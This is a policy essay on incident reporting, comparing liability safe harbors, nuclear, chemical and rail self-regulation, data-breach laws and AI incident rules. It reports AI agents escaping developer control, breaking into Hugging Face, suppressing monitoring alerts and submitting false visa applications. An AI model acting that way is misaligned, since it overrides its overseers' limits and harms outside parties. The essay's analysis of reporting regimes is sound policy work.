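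A White House memo dated 7 December tells agencies to look for ways to encourage companies to share more, both with the government and with one another, according to Geller (2026), in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*. Stan adds that agencies have 12 months, that they should propose ways to ease liability from reporting, and that companies remain responsible for fixing the flaws they report. The memo covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose.

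This is an instruction to develop safe harbors and does not create one. Until an agency changes its rules, companies that report can only guess how it will treat them. The FAA's early near-miss scheme collapsed after the agency withdrew a promise of immunity, so a 12-month promise may encourage less candour than intended, particularly if investigations begin after it ends.

A federal agency can also waive only its own penalties. It can't stop a customer from suing, and it can't bind the states, as California showed four days after the task force met.

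### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights a community shares (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

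The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from those practices, and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the maximum would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If it counted one violation by each defendant for each of a million misled users, the maximum would be $5 billion.

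According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that agents had escaped its control more than 80 times in testing. The company had told the public about 27. If both figures count the same kind of event, the public had heard of at most a third. The state had served a subpoena on 30 September, so legal compulsion, or the prospect of it, may have led OpenAI to admit to escapes it had not shared voluntarily. OpenAI might answer that many of the escapes it had not made public were trivial.

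*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also cites material OpenAI did publish, including an October report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem, and that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

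A lawyer at another AI company could see this case as a reason to publish less, because OpenAI's frank account gave the state material, or as a reason to publish more, because the state is also attacking the gap between what OpenAI knew and what it told the public. Which view prevails may depend on how the court treats the published reports. If they count in OpenAI's favour when the judge considers whether it deceived anyone, candour will look safer than it does now.

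### What victims would lose

Broad immunity shifts losses onto people outside the scheme. If an AI agent damaged someone's data or business and reporting the incident wiped out all liability, the victim would have to bear the loss. Florida's voters were responding to a related complaint, that patients did not know about errors their hospitals knew about.

Liability also gives companies a reason to prevent incidents. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer 2 and spares outsiders an expected loss of 5 (these numbers are also invented). A developer that must pay for the harm buys the safeguard. If reporting the incident afterwards removes that liability, the developer can skip the safeguard and save 2 while outsiders lose 5. Society is then 3 worse off, so the immunity is worthwhile only if the lessons shared because of it prevent more than 3 of harm elsewhere. The waiver for pilots limits this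 problem by excluding accidents, crimes and deliberate violations. An AI safe harbor with the same exclusions would cover an agent that probed a forbidden system and stopped, but probably not one that broke into another company.

Lawsuits can also produce lessons. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor, surveyed and interviewed hospital staff for *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013) and found that malpractice claims revealed errors that hospitals' own reporting systems had missed. Many hospitals had become more open with patients even though they could still be sued. Her respondents worked in patient safety and risk management, so they may have favoured openness more than their colleagues did.

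Being open about errors may also reduce claims. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) studied the University of Michigan's health system, which began telling patients about errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. The monthly rate of new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters. Claims may also have been falling in the rest of the state, and telling a patient is different from telling a competitor. But the result weakens the assumption that admitting a mistake always makes lawsuits more likely.

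Defenders of protection reply that the law can shield an organisation's analysis while leaving the facts open to everyone. US accident investigation already works roughly this way. A plaintiff can't use the NTSB's conclusion about the probable cause of a crash in a lawsuit for damages, but can use its investigators' factual reports, such as measurements of the wreckage. Investigators can speak frankly, and victims' families can still sue, with their lawyers hiring experts to argue about the cause.

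This division would help AI developers if they kept good records. An agent's actions leave logs, whereas a nurse's mistake may leave no record except somebody's memory. Hoefer notes that the October guidance asks developers to keep tamper-resistant logs. A court could order a developer to produce them while protecting the engineers' discussion of why the safeguards failed. In a case like California's, the state would still learn what the agents did, and the company could write an after-action report without the state using its analysis against it in court.

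Facts are harder to separate from analysis when there are thousands of agents. Someone has to search the logs, reconstruct what happened and decide which events count as a loss of control. The figure of 80 incidents depends on these judgements. If the law treats the figure as analysis, a company can keep it secret by handing over millions of lines of logs and leaving its opponents to count. Treating it as fact would give companies a reason not to count incidents at all. Legislators could avoid both results by requiring a short factual statement of each incident's time, affected systems and harm, and by protecting only what the company writes about causes and remedies.

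## Can an industry make its own members share?

A company may keep its failures to itself even when it no longer fears lawsuits. Three US industries have tried to get every company to join a common scheme without a law requiring them to. Nuclear operators succeeded by inspecting and grading one another. Chemical makers adopted a common programme but for years let each company assess itself. The largest freight railroads promised in 2023 to join a confidential reporting scheme, then ran only small trials.

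### How nuclear operators hold one another to it

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated told the industry to set and police its own standards, and in December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it ever since. INPO has 22 members, whose dues supply most of its yearly budget of about $110 million. It describes its methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in 2026 by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

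Suppose a pump fails at one plant because of a worn seal that other plants also use. The lesson travels as follows:

1. The plant enters the failure in INPO's database. It has six working days for the most urgent events, about a month for the next group and 90 days for the rest.
2. INPO's analysts screen the report and compare it with others, including foreign ones that arrive through the World Association of Nuclear Operators.
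3. If the lesson applies widely, INPO publishes an event report at one of four levels. Levels 3 and 4 only inform. Levels 1 and 2 contain recommendations, and every member has to act on them.
4. A team visits each plant about every two years and checks whether its response to those recommendations works. Staff from other plants serve on the team, which has 18 to 25 people for a full review.
5. The plant gets a grade from 1 (best) to 5, which the team reports to the utility's chief executive.
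6. Once a year, INPO's president gathers the chief executives in a private room and shows them everyone's grades.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil drilling, described that meeting. About 40 percent of the 66 sites were rated 1, and 10 to 15 percent were rated 3 or 4. An executive whose plant was rated 4 had to explain the rating to the others on the spot. At the dinner, INPO named only the plants rated 1.

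A poor grade also costs money. The utilities insure their plants through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which sees the grades and charges less for plants with better ones. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and by 2011 none had left. INPO can also suspend a member that ignores it. If INPO finds that a plant has broken federal rules, it tells the managers to report the violation, and if they don't, it makes sure the NRC finds out.

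INPO is therefore not a neutral operator, because it both collects the reports and judges the people who send them. This works partly because inspectors spend two weeks on site, with access to records and staff, and may well find what a plant left out. In the ten-firm model of repeated dealing, sharing broke down when withholding was hard to detect, and the visits make it easier to detect. The visits also let INPO check whether plants act on the lessons it sends out, which NASA can't do when it sends an aviation alert.

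INPO gives main generators as an example. Generator failures that cut power production or prolonged a shutdown doubled between 1999 and 2003, and unplanned reactor shutdowns caused by generator problems rose from two a year to about five. INPO began sending specialist teams to plants in 2004 and stopped when performance improved. It resumed monitoring in 2016 because related equipment was causing trouble again. The numbers are small, so chance could explain some of the rise and fall, but the relapse suggests that plants may need reminding of a lesson they have already adopted.

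Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), called this self-regulation a surprising success. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, he traced it to executives' belief that a disaster at one plant would seriously harm all the others. They had good reason to believe this, since the reaction to Three Mile Island kept the industry from expanding for more than three decades. The Price-Anderson Act also requires every reactor owner to help pay if one accident does more damage than the plant's own insurance covers. Devanney, a blogger on nuclear power, argues that Three Mile Island made owners realise they were one another's insurers.

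### Peach Bottom

INPO's reputation for toughness rests largely on the shutdown of Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. According to the oil spill commission, INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to shut the plant, and the industry learned that INPO had "a great deal of clout". INPO's president, Zack Pate, gave a different account in a confidential letter to the utility's directors, which a senior executive at the utility forwarded to the NRC (Austin 1988).

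INPO found declining performance at Peach Bottom in December 1984 and graded the plant 5 a year later. In April 1986, Pate complained to the chief executive that the plant had not trained its operators on earlier control-rod errors at other plants, although one had just happened at Peach Bottom. That October, INPO improved the grade from 5 to 4. The NRC closed the plant on 31 March 1987, after General Electric engineers reported that operators were sleeping on duty. The utility had hired the engineers to make its operators more professional, and they went to the NRC after telling the managers had achieved nothing.

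Pate's account is more believable because he had good reason to credit INPO with the shutdown but didn't. Peer pressure had failed for more than two years, and the plant had run for nearly 15 months after receiving a 5, the worst grade. INPO had more influence once the NRC had acted. It gave Peach Bottom another 5 in September 1987, and Pate asked the company to send his letter to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs.

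US nuclear plants have far fewer emergency shutdowns than they did in the 1980s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC's rules and better equipment also helped, and there are no plants outside INPO for comparison. But emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years, and INPO says its goal of halving serious equipment and operating events from their 2021 level is "proving to be challenging".

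### Chemical companies that graded themselves

Chemical companies also shared a bad reputation. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 by making Responsible Care, a programme that began in Canada, a condition of membership. Members accepted six codes with more than 100 management practices for tasks such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. Workshops let members exchange what worked.

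Under the codes, each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The codes did not specify how much pollution a company had to cut. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for failing to follow the codes.

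King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database of emissions reported by US factories. Membership grew from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and member firms owned about a third of the facilities.

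A raw total of emissions would be misleading, so they divided each chemical's emissions by the amount that triggers a federal duty to report a spill. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so one pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. Next, they predicted each facility's emissions from its size, s, as a + b₁s + b₂s², estimating a, b₁ and b₂ separately for each line of business and year. A facility's relative emissions were its actual emissions minus the predicted emissions. A firm counted as improving if the average of this difference across its facilities fell from one year to the next.

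The firms that joined tended to be large, well known, and dirtier than others of their size and type. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and in the simpler regressions they improved more slowly. That gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but this test is weak because it relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period.

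King and Lenox think opportunism explains the pattern. A company with a poor record had the most to gain from the programme's reputation, and it could relax its efforts after joining because outsiders couldn't tell it from cleaner members. A more charitable explanation is that useful lessons may have reached non-members too, since the codes asked members to audit and train their suppliers and customers. That would hide the benefit in a comparison between the groups. Emissions across the industry did fall by nearly half, though the decline sped up after 1990 only among non-members. Emissions are also an incomplete measure, because a company could have prevented explosions or injuries without changing its yearly releases.

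The National Commission on the oil spill cites a more favourable analysis of Responsible Care, in which executives from leading firms pressed laggards at industry meetings to follow the codes. King and Lenox knew of such pressure but did not find that it produced results. The outcome may have differed from INPO's because a nuclear executive faces a grade that other plants' staff helped to set, while a chemical executive could point to a form the company had filled in itself.

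The industry did tighten the programme. When Lenox presented follow-up research in 2002, the industry replied that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that members now needed outside verification of their security, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Compulsory audits followed. In the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, Basta called the change "remarkable" for an industry under economic strain. King wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that, according to a federal report, his work with Lenox helped the programme achieve its promise.

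Neither of these measures the effect on pollution, and King and Lenox's data end before the audits began. An auditor can confirm that a company has a system for reducing waste without showing that its waste has fallen. The case is therefore good evidence that self-assessment failed but much weaker evidence that certification worked.

### The railroads' promise

The rail scheme, C3RS, asks railroads to give up their power to punish workers who report, which neither INPO nor Responsible Care touches. Employees send NASA accounts of close calls, mistakes and minor rule violations. The railroad may not discipline them if nobody was hurt, no hazardous material escaped and they did not break the law wilfully. GAO's *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022) counted 23 members that August, including Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, and several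 commuter and small freight lines. None of the large freight companies, known as Class I railroads, was participating fully.

On 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern train carrying dangerous chemicals derailed at East Palestine, Ohio. Within about a month, all seven Class I railroads had promised to join the federal close call reporting program, according to FreightWaves' *Class I railroads pledge to sign on to federal close call reporting*. Later accounts refer to six railroads because two merged that April.

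Norfolk Southern then agreed to a trial for members of two unions in three cities, and BNSF agreed to one for its train dispatchers. The other four did not start trials. A working group of railroads, unions and officials from the regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), spent two years on the companies' objections. The FRA ended the group in 2025 after it had "reached an impasse". That August, CBS News reported that none of the six was a full member (*Railroad companies fail to join safety program after toxic Ohio derailment*). In February 2026, Cassity was still urging them to join (*Class I railroads must join confidential close call reporting system*). The FRA has since published *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026), which reviews how one company ran its trial but was not designed to show whether accidents fell.

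The companies say that C3RS is slow and cumbersome, that their internal programmes work at least as well, and that careless employees could use it repeatedly to escape discipline. The last concern resembles the FAA's 1979 complaint about pilots with blank forms, and a limit on repeated use might address it. Fortune (2024) reports that the railroads wanted to keep the power to discipline some workers who use the system. That demand is harder to settle by adjusting the rules, because a worker who expects punishment won't report.

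There is some evidence that C3RS works. An FRA analysis in 2024 found that accidents and incidents per million train miles fell by about 20 percent at participating railroads, against 3 percent at the others. However, the participants chose to join, and they may already have had better relations with their staff. A government research centre found better evidence of uptake. One railroad built training around reports, with employees acting out the events, and others copied it. The large freight companies reply that they are getting safer anyway. The Association of American Railroads' *FRA data confirm freight rail achieved record safety performance in 2025* (2026) calls 2025 a record year, which may be true but doesn't show whether confidential reporting would have made it safer still.

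Membership can lapse even after both sides have agreed to it. In 2016 Amtrak's unions temporarily left C3RS during a dispute over contracts and a new zero-tolerance safety policy. On 3 April, an Amtrak train hit a backhoe on the track near Chester, Pennsylvania, killing two workers and injuring 39 people. Investigators found more than two dozen unsafe conditions, and the NTSB concluded that a scheme like C3RS could have prevented the accident, though it had no way to know whether anyone would have reported the lapses that caused it.

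### Why only one of the three worked

| | Nuclear (INPO) | Chemicals (before audits) | Large freight railroads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 22 | About 180 | 6 |
| Harm to the rest from one company's accident | Very large | Considerable, through public opinion | Probably modest |
| Can others see who isn't sharing? | Usually, through inspections | Rarely | Yes, since refusal to join is public |
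| Penalty | Low grades, higher premiums, suspension | Expulsion, never used | None |
| Regulator's role | Can close a plant, and uses INPO's data | No part in the programme | Sponsors the scheme but doesn't require it |

Having few members and public scrutiny are not enough to make an industry share. There are fewer freight railroads than nuclear utilities, and newspapers, unions and a cabinet secretary all pointed out which railroads had not joined, but those companies suffered little for it. Their customers are shippers who may have no other line to use, while an airline passenger can refuse to fly. The East Palestine derailment cost Norfolk Southern more than $1 billion, but its competitors kept running trains.

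A shared reputation seems to explain why industries start programmes better than it explains whether those programmes succeed. Nash, who studied the environmental codes of US trade associations, found them only in industries that the public or government thought unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. The chemical industry was one of these, but its programme had little effect on members' emissions. The UK government's *Using behavioural insights in developing alternatives to regulation*, drawing on a wider review, reports that the threat of regulation can push companies to set up a scheme, but monitoring may do more to improve what they do afterwards. The railroads' pledge fits this pattern, since they made it when public anger was greatest and nobody could penalise them for failing to keep it.

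That leaves independent inspection and a credible penalty as the clearest differences between INPO and the other two. Three cases that differ in so many ways can't show which of these matters more, and Peach Bottom suggests that INPO's own penalties were weak until the NRC used its power. King and Lenox similarly concluded that such schemes may need sanctions from "informed outsiders" who can investigate companies and have no stake in the result.

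### Can other industries copy INPO?

Critics of the comparison have a good case. Nuclear operators were few, each needed a federal licence, and regulation had limited competition between them. They also already shared an insurer. Members of an industry association without these advantages might leave, and antitrust law restricts the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on one another. INPO is also expensive. Its total budget is about 37 times the cost of NASA's aviation scheme and averages $5 million per member, and members also supply some 650 people a year for short visits.

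Some of these conditions matter less than they seem. Deregulation has since made some utilities competitors, and they have kept sharing through INPO. The National Commission on the oil spill thought oil companies had the money to build something similar, and a motive because one blowout had threatened the whole industry, though it warned against copying INPO wholesale. It also noted that INPO does not campaign for nuclear power, a separation any industry could choose. Oil's technical standards came from the American Petroleum Institute, which also lobbied against regulation, and one industry representative said the standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator". Responsible Care likewise belonged to a trade association whose job was to protect chemical companies from government intervention.

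Insurers could also help in other industries. An insurer that bases premiums on an outside inspection gives companies a reason to accept inspection even if their customers never hear about it. But insurers need enough claims or near misses to learn which practices reduce losses, and those competing for business may be reluctant to demand more than their rivals do.

INPO's secrecy is harder to defend. It keeps plant reports within the industry and asks members to keep its documents out of litigation. It says staff would stop speaking frankly if outsiders could misuse what they told inspectors. But people living near Peach Bottom did not learn in early 1986 that the industry's own inspectors had put the plant in the lowest category. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* argues that whatever safety culture the industry had began with protesters, who learned enough engineering to identify particular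 plants' faults. That would have been harder if all the information had stayed within the industry.

Secrecy also makes INPO hard to evaluate. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because federal law had made factories' emissions public. Outsiders can't run the same test on INPO's grades, so much of the evidence for its success comes from INPO itself or from people it gave access.

The privacy of INPO's conversations is tolerable because the NRC inspects the same plants and publishes its inspection reports, along with the event reports that the law requires plants to file. A secret peer-review system in an industry without such a regulator would leave outsiders with only the members' word that the poor performers were improving.

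## What does compulsory reporting add?

A law can require reports from organisations that would not volunteer them, probably including some with the worst records. Voluntary reports don't show how many incidents occurred, since ten reports could come from an industry that had ten incidents or a thousand. If a reporting duty is well enforced and most organisations comply, the number of reports is close to the real total, and anyone can compare it with last year's.

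Opponents of compulsory reporting worry that it makes reports less informative. A company that has to report to a body that can punish it will send only what the law requires and have lawyers check every sentence. Legislators usually limit the duty to serious harm to keep the burden manageable, so near misses are left out. Staff who used to report freely may also become guarded once their accounts can lead to a fine.

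### What happened when the law required reports

Data breach laws offer the best test of whether compulsory reporting reveals incidents that companies would otherwise keep quiet. California's law, which took effect in 2003, was the first to make companies tell people that their personal data had been stolen. In early 2005, the data broker ChoicePoint told about 35,000 Californians that criminals had obtained their records. It had no such duty in other states, and it notified roughly 110,000 people there only after a public outcry.

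Every other state eventually passed a similar law, but in different years. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, made use of the different dates. They compared the identity theft that consumers reported to the Federal Trade Commission before and after each law, from 2002 to 2009, allowing for lasting differences between states and for national trends. They estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 percent on average. An earlier version, with data only to 2006, found no statistically significant effect, so the result is somewhat fragile. The estimate may also be too low, since a warning letter can prompt people to notice and report thefts they would have missed.

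A fall of 6 percent is modest, but few studies of reporting measure harm at all. The fall does not show that companies learned from one another, because customers who receive a breach notice can freeze their credit. Many notices also leave out how the attackers got in, which other companies would need to know.

Medical device makers have a broader duty to tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days. They file more than a million reports a year. In a *BMJ* study, Everhart and colleagues (2025) examined about 4.4 million of these reports and found that 71 percent arrived on time, while about 9 percent were more than six months late. The rest were up to six months late or had no usable date.

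Regulators can also weaken a reporting duty by granting exceptions. For years, the FDA let some manufacturers summarise well-known problems in a database the public could not see. Jewett (2019) reported for Kaiser Health News that in 2016 the public database received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the hidden one received nearly 10,000. The FDA ended the arrangement in 2019 and released the records.

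Hospitals often ignore reporting duties or don't realise that they apply. They made only five of the 15 compulsory reports due for the 2018 Medicare patients. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general estimated that, of every 100 harm events nationwide, only 12 met a state's criteria for compulsory reporting and hospitals had reported one. By contrast, a voluntary scheme captures an estimated 91 percent of bird strikes. Reporting seems to depend more on whether people recognise an event, and whether it embarrasses them, than on whether the law requires a report.

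Pennsylvania went further than most states by requiring hospitals to report near misses too. All reports go to the state's Patient Safety Authority, which cannot fine or close a hospital. Only the serious ones also go to the health department, which can. Hospitals file well over 200,000 reports a year, and the great majority describe events that did no serious harm. A state can therefore compel near-miss reports in large numbers if a neutral operator receives them, though the total doesn't show how many events hospitals leave out.

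### Duties for serious harm, volunteers for the rest

Most mature industries use a hybrid. The law requires reports of serious harm, and a separate voluntary channel collects the smaller events.

| US industry | The law requires | Voluntary channel |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Immediate notice of accidents and listed serious incidents to the NTSB | ASRS and the airlines' own programmes |
| Nuclear power | Reports of specified events to the NRC | INPO's database, which members must use under its own rules |
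| Rail | Reports of accidents above set levels of injury or damage to the FRA | C3RS |
| Medical devices | Manufacturers' reports to the FDA | Reports to the FDA from doctors and patients |
| Hospitals | Reports of listed events, in many states | Patient Safety Organizations |

The split between compulsory and voluntary reporting roughly follows what outsiders can see. Nobody can hide a crashed airliner, so the government can enforce a duty to report it. A misheard altitude may leave little trace, so a law requiring pilots to report one would still depend on their willingness. The duty to report accidents also makes the voluntary channel easier to defend. Because NASA passes accident reports to investigators, critics can't accuse it of using its promise of confidentiality to hide crashes.

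CSET recommends a hybrid for AI too, with a third channel for the public and an independent agency to investigate the worst incidents. It does so partly because relying on voluntary reports in healthcare left incidents uncounted and produced data that analysts could not compare. The criticism is fair, but the hospitals' record under compulsory rules suggests that compulsory reporting alone would not have fixed either problem.

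### The long wait for a US cyber rule

Cybersecurity has had voluntary sharing for decades, and in 2022 Congress tried to add compulsory reporting with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. Operators of essential services will have 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The duty begins only when CISA's detailed rule takes effect, and CISA missed Congress's deadline for finishing it. The rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November 2026, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026), so no company had been required to report under the law more than four and a half years after Congress passed it.

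The rule is hard to write partly because it covers about 316,000 organisations, by CISA's 2024 estimate. Many already report to somebody else. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* notes that one incident at a utility can trigger reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, wants policymakers to tie each reporting duty to a stated public purpose. This would settle some arguments about deadlines. A report written within 72 hours can warn other companies that an attack is under way, but it will rarely explain why the defences failed, because the cause is usually still unknown. A regulator that wants the explanation has to ask again weeks later.

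Congress also gave these compulsory reports more protection than companies get when they share voluntarily under the 2015 Act. A plaintiff can't use the report, or drafts written solely to prepare it, as evidence in court, and regulators generally can't penalise a company on the basis of the report alone. On paper, then, requiring reports doesn't have to make companies less candid, but nobody can check this in practice until the reports start to arrive.

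### What AI developers must report

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that no US federal law clearly requires AI companies to report an agent that escapes its limits. States and the EU have their own rules.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | Start of 2027 | August 2025 |
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with the most computing power | Frontier developers | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models |
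| What | A "critical safety incident" | Essentially the same | A "serious incident" |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour reports, a suitable authority such as the police | DIGIT, a new state body | The EU's AI Office |

Illinois has passed a law with the same 72-hour deadline and nearly the same definition, also starting in 2027. In Europe, where the deadline is vague, a voluntary code of practice gives signatories from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

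The definitions matter more than the deadlines. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, and California officials said that the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The wording of the law makes their conclusion unsurprising. It counts four kinds of event as a critical safety incident:

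- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

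Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the last could have applied. The agents did get past OpenAI's controls, but the state would have had to argue that they deceived the company, that the test was not designed to provoke deception, and that the episode made a catastrophe materially more likely. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the standard. From 2027 California is due to publish a yearly anonymised summary of incidents reported to it, but on present evidence it may receive very few reports.

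OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's proposed test as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This test would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. It would probably not cover an agent that escaped its limits inside OpenAI's own network, or one that entered false information in a public form, since neither gets past anyone else's security.

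Penalties would still be weak under a wider definition. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer expects reporting an incident to cost it $5 million in legal fees and lost business, and sees a 20 percent chance that the state will find out if it stays silent. Staying silent would then cost it $200,000 in fines on average, far less than reporting. Most companies don't break the law whenever it pays, and SB 53 protects some employees who raise the alarm, which makes discovery more likely. But when it's arguable whether an event must be reported, the developer has a financial reason to decide that it need not be.

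OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta say it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report it. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property. The European Commission's guidance also includes cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding. The vague duty was still useful, because it gave a regulator that can impose fines a reason to ask for more than the company had offered. California obtained more detail only after it served a subpoena.

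SB 53 was meant partly to produce evidence for better laws later. In the Carnegie Endowment study *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while government bodies check the claims. They think California will have to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face case supports this view, since the state's reporting rule missed the kind of event that legislators would most want to know about.

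### The federal statement of October 2026

On 9 October 2026, the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and repair the harm. They called this a national security obligation and "not optional", according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The statement named no penalty or means of enforcement.

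This is hard to call a legal duty. The officials cited a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies, which President Trump has described as "morally binding". At its first official meeting six days later, the task force discussed no new laws or rules, Stan reports. It did assign Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other problems. Companies may comply anyway, because they want government contracts and would rather not give Congress a reason to legislate. The chemical makers and railroads also made promises under political pressure, and kept them poorly once it eased.

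The events that prompted the statement could also discourage reports. Anthropic had voluntarily told the government that one of its test models had submitted false visa applications. The officials responded by publicly describing the "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems. They had reason to be annoyed, as the company had discovered the incidents in late September and some dated from months earlier. Still, a company that has found something similar might hesitate to report it after seeing the White House criticise the one that came forward. A month later the task force was considering leniency for companies that report, which suggests that some officials saw the problem.

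### Voluntary practices with a wider definition

A week after the statement, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. It uses the government's term for advanced AI, "super intelligence" (SI), and defines an SI *control incident* as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator has set to limit the task or keep humans in charge. These actions count whether they happen in development, testing or use, and whether or not they affect anyone outside the company.

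"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to do it. If an agent obeys instructions that a criminal hid in a web page, the agencies do not treat that as a control incident. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but had a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

The Hugging Face break-in easily fits this definition, as would an agent making an unauthorised payment or messaging strangers. Under the last three practices, which concern reporting, the organisation should coordinate with the people affected, notify the government, and share information publicly. The United States therefore has a broad voluntary definition alongside narrow ones that companies must follow.

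Legislators could not copy the broad definition into law as it stands. The agencies leave a severity scale for future work, and without one, the law would rely on the word "significant" to distinguish an agent that opened a forbidden file from one that attacked a hospital. A company facing a fine for not reporting would either report everything to be safe or dispute what "significant" means.

### GovAI's proposals

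GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, published its answer in September. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public had learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, AI firms, companies that agents had attacked and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. It recommends that lawmakers:

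1. extend compulsory reporting to near misses;
2. cover incidents during training, evaluation and a developer's internal use;
3. require independent investigations of the more serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways of tracing an agent's actions to its source;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. try out safe harbors for candid, early reports;
7. require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and see that the lessons reach the rest of the industry.

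Covering training and evaluation is the easiest of these to defend. The Hugging Face agents were being tested at the time, and the company responsible has asked for much the same change. Preserving data is also sensible, because logs are easier to keep than to reconstruct. Hospitals often no longer had the full report of a harm event when the US inspector general asked for it. Tracing would help victims, who can see that something has broken into their system but may not know whose agent it was.

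The case for independent investigation rests largely on transport, where investigators independent of the airlines have worked out the causes of crashes for decades. GovAI says that the voluntary inquiries into the Hugging Face incident produced concrete lessons, but that their limited scope left important questions open. Neither California nor the EU requires an outside investigation. Requiring one would stop the developer from limiting the scope, but the investigators would need the skills and computing power to reconstruct what hundreds of agents did.

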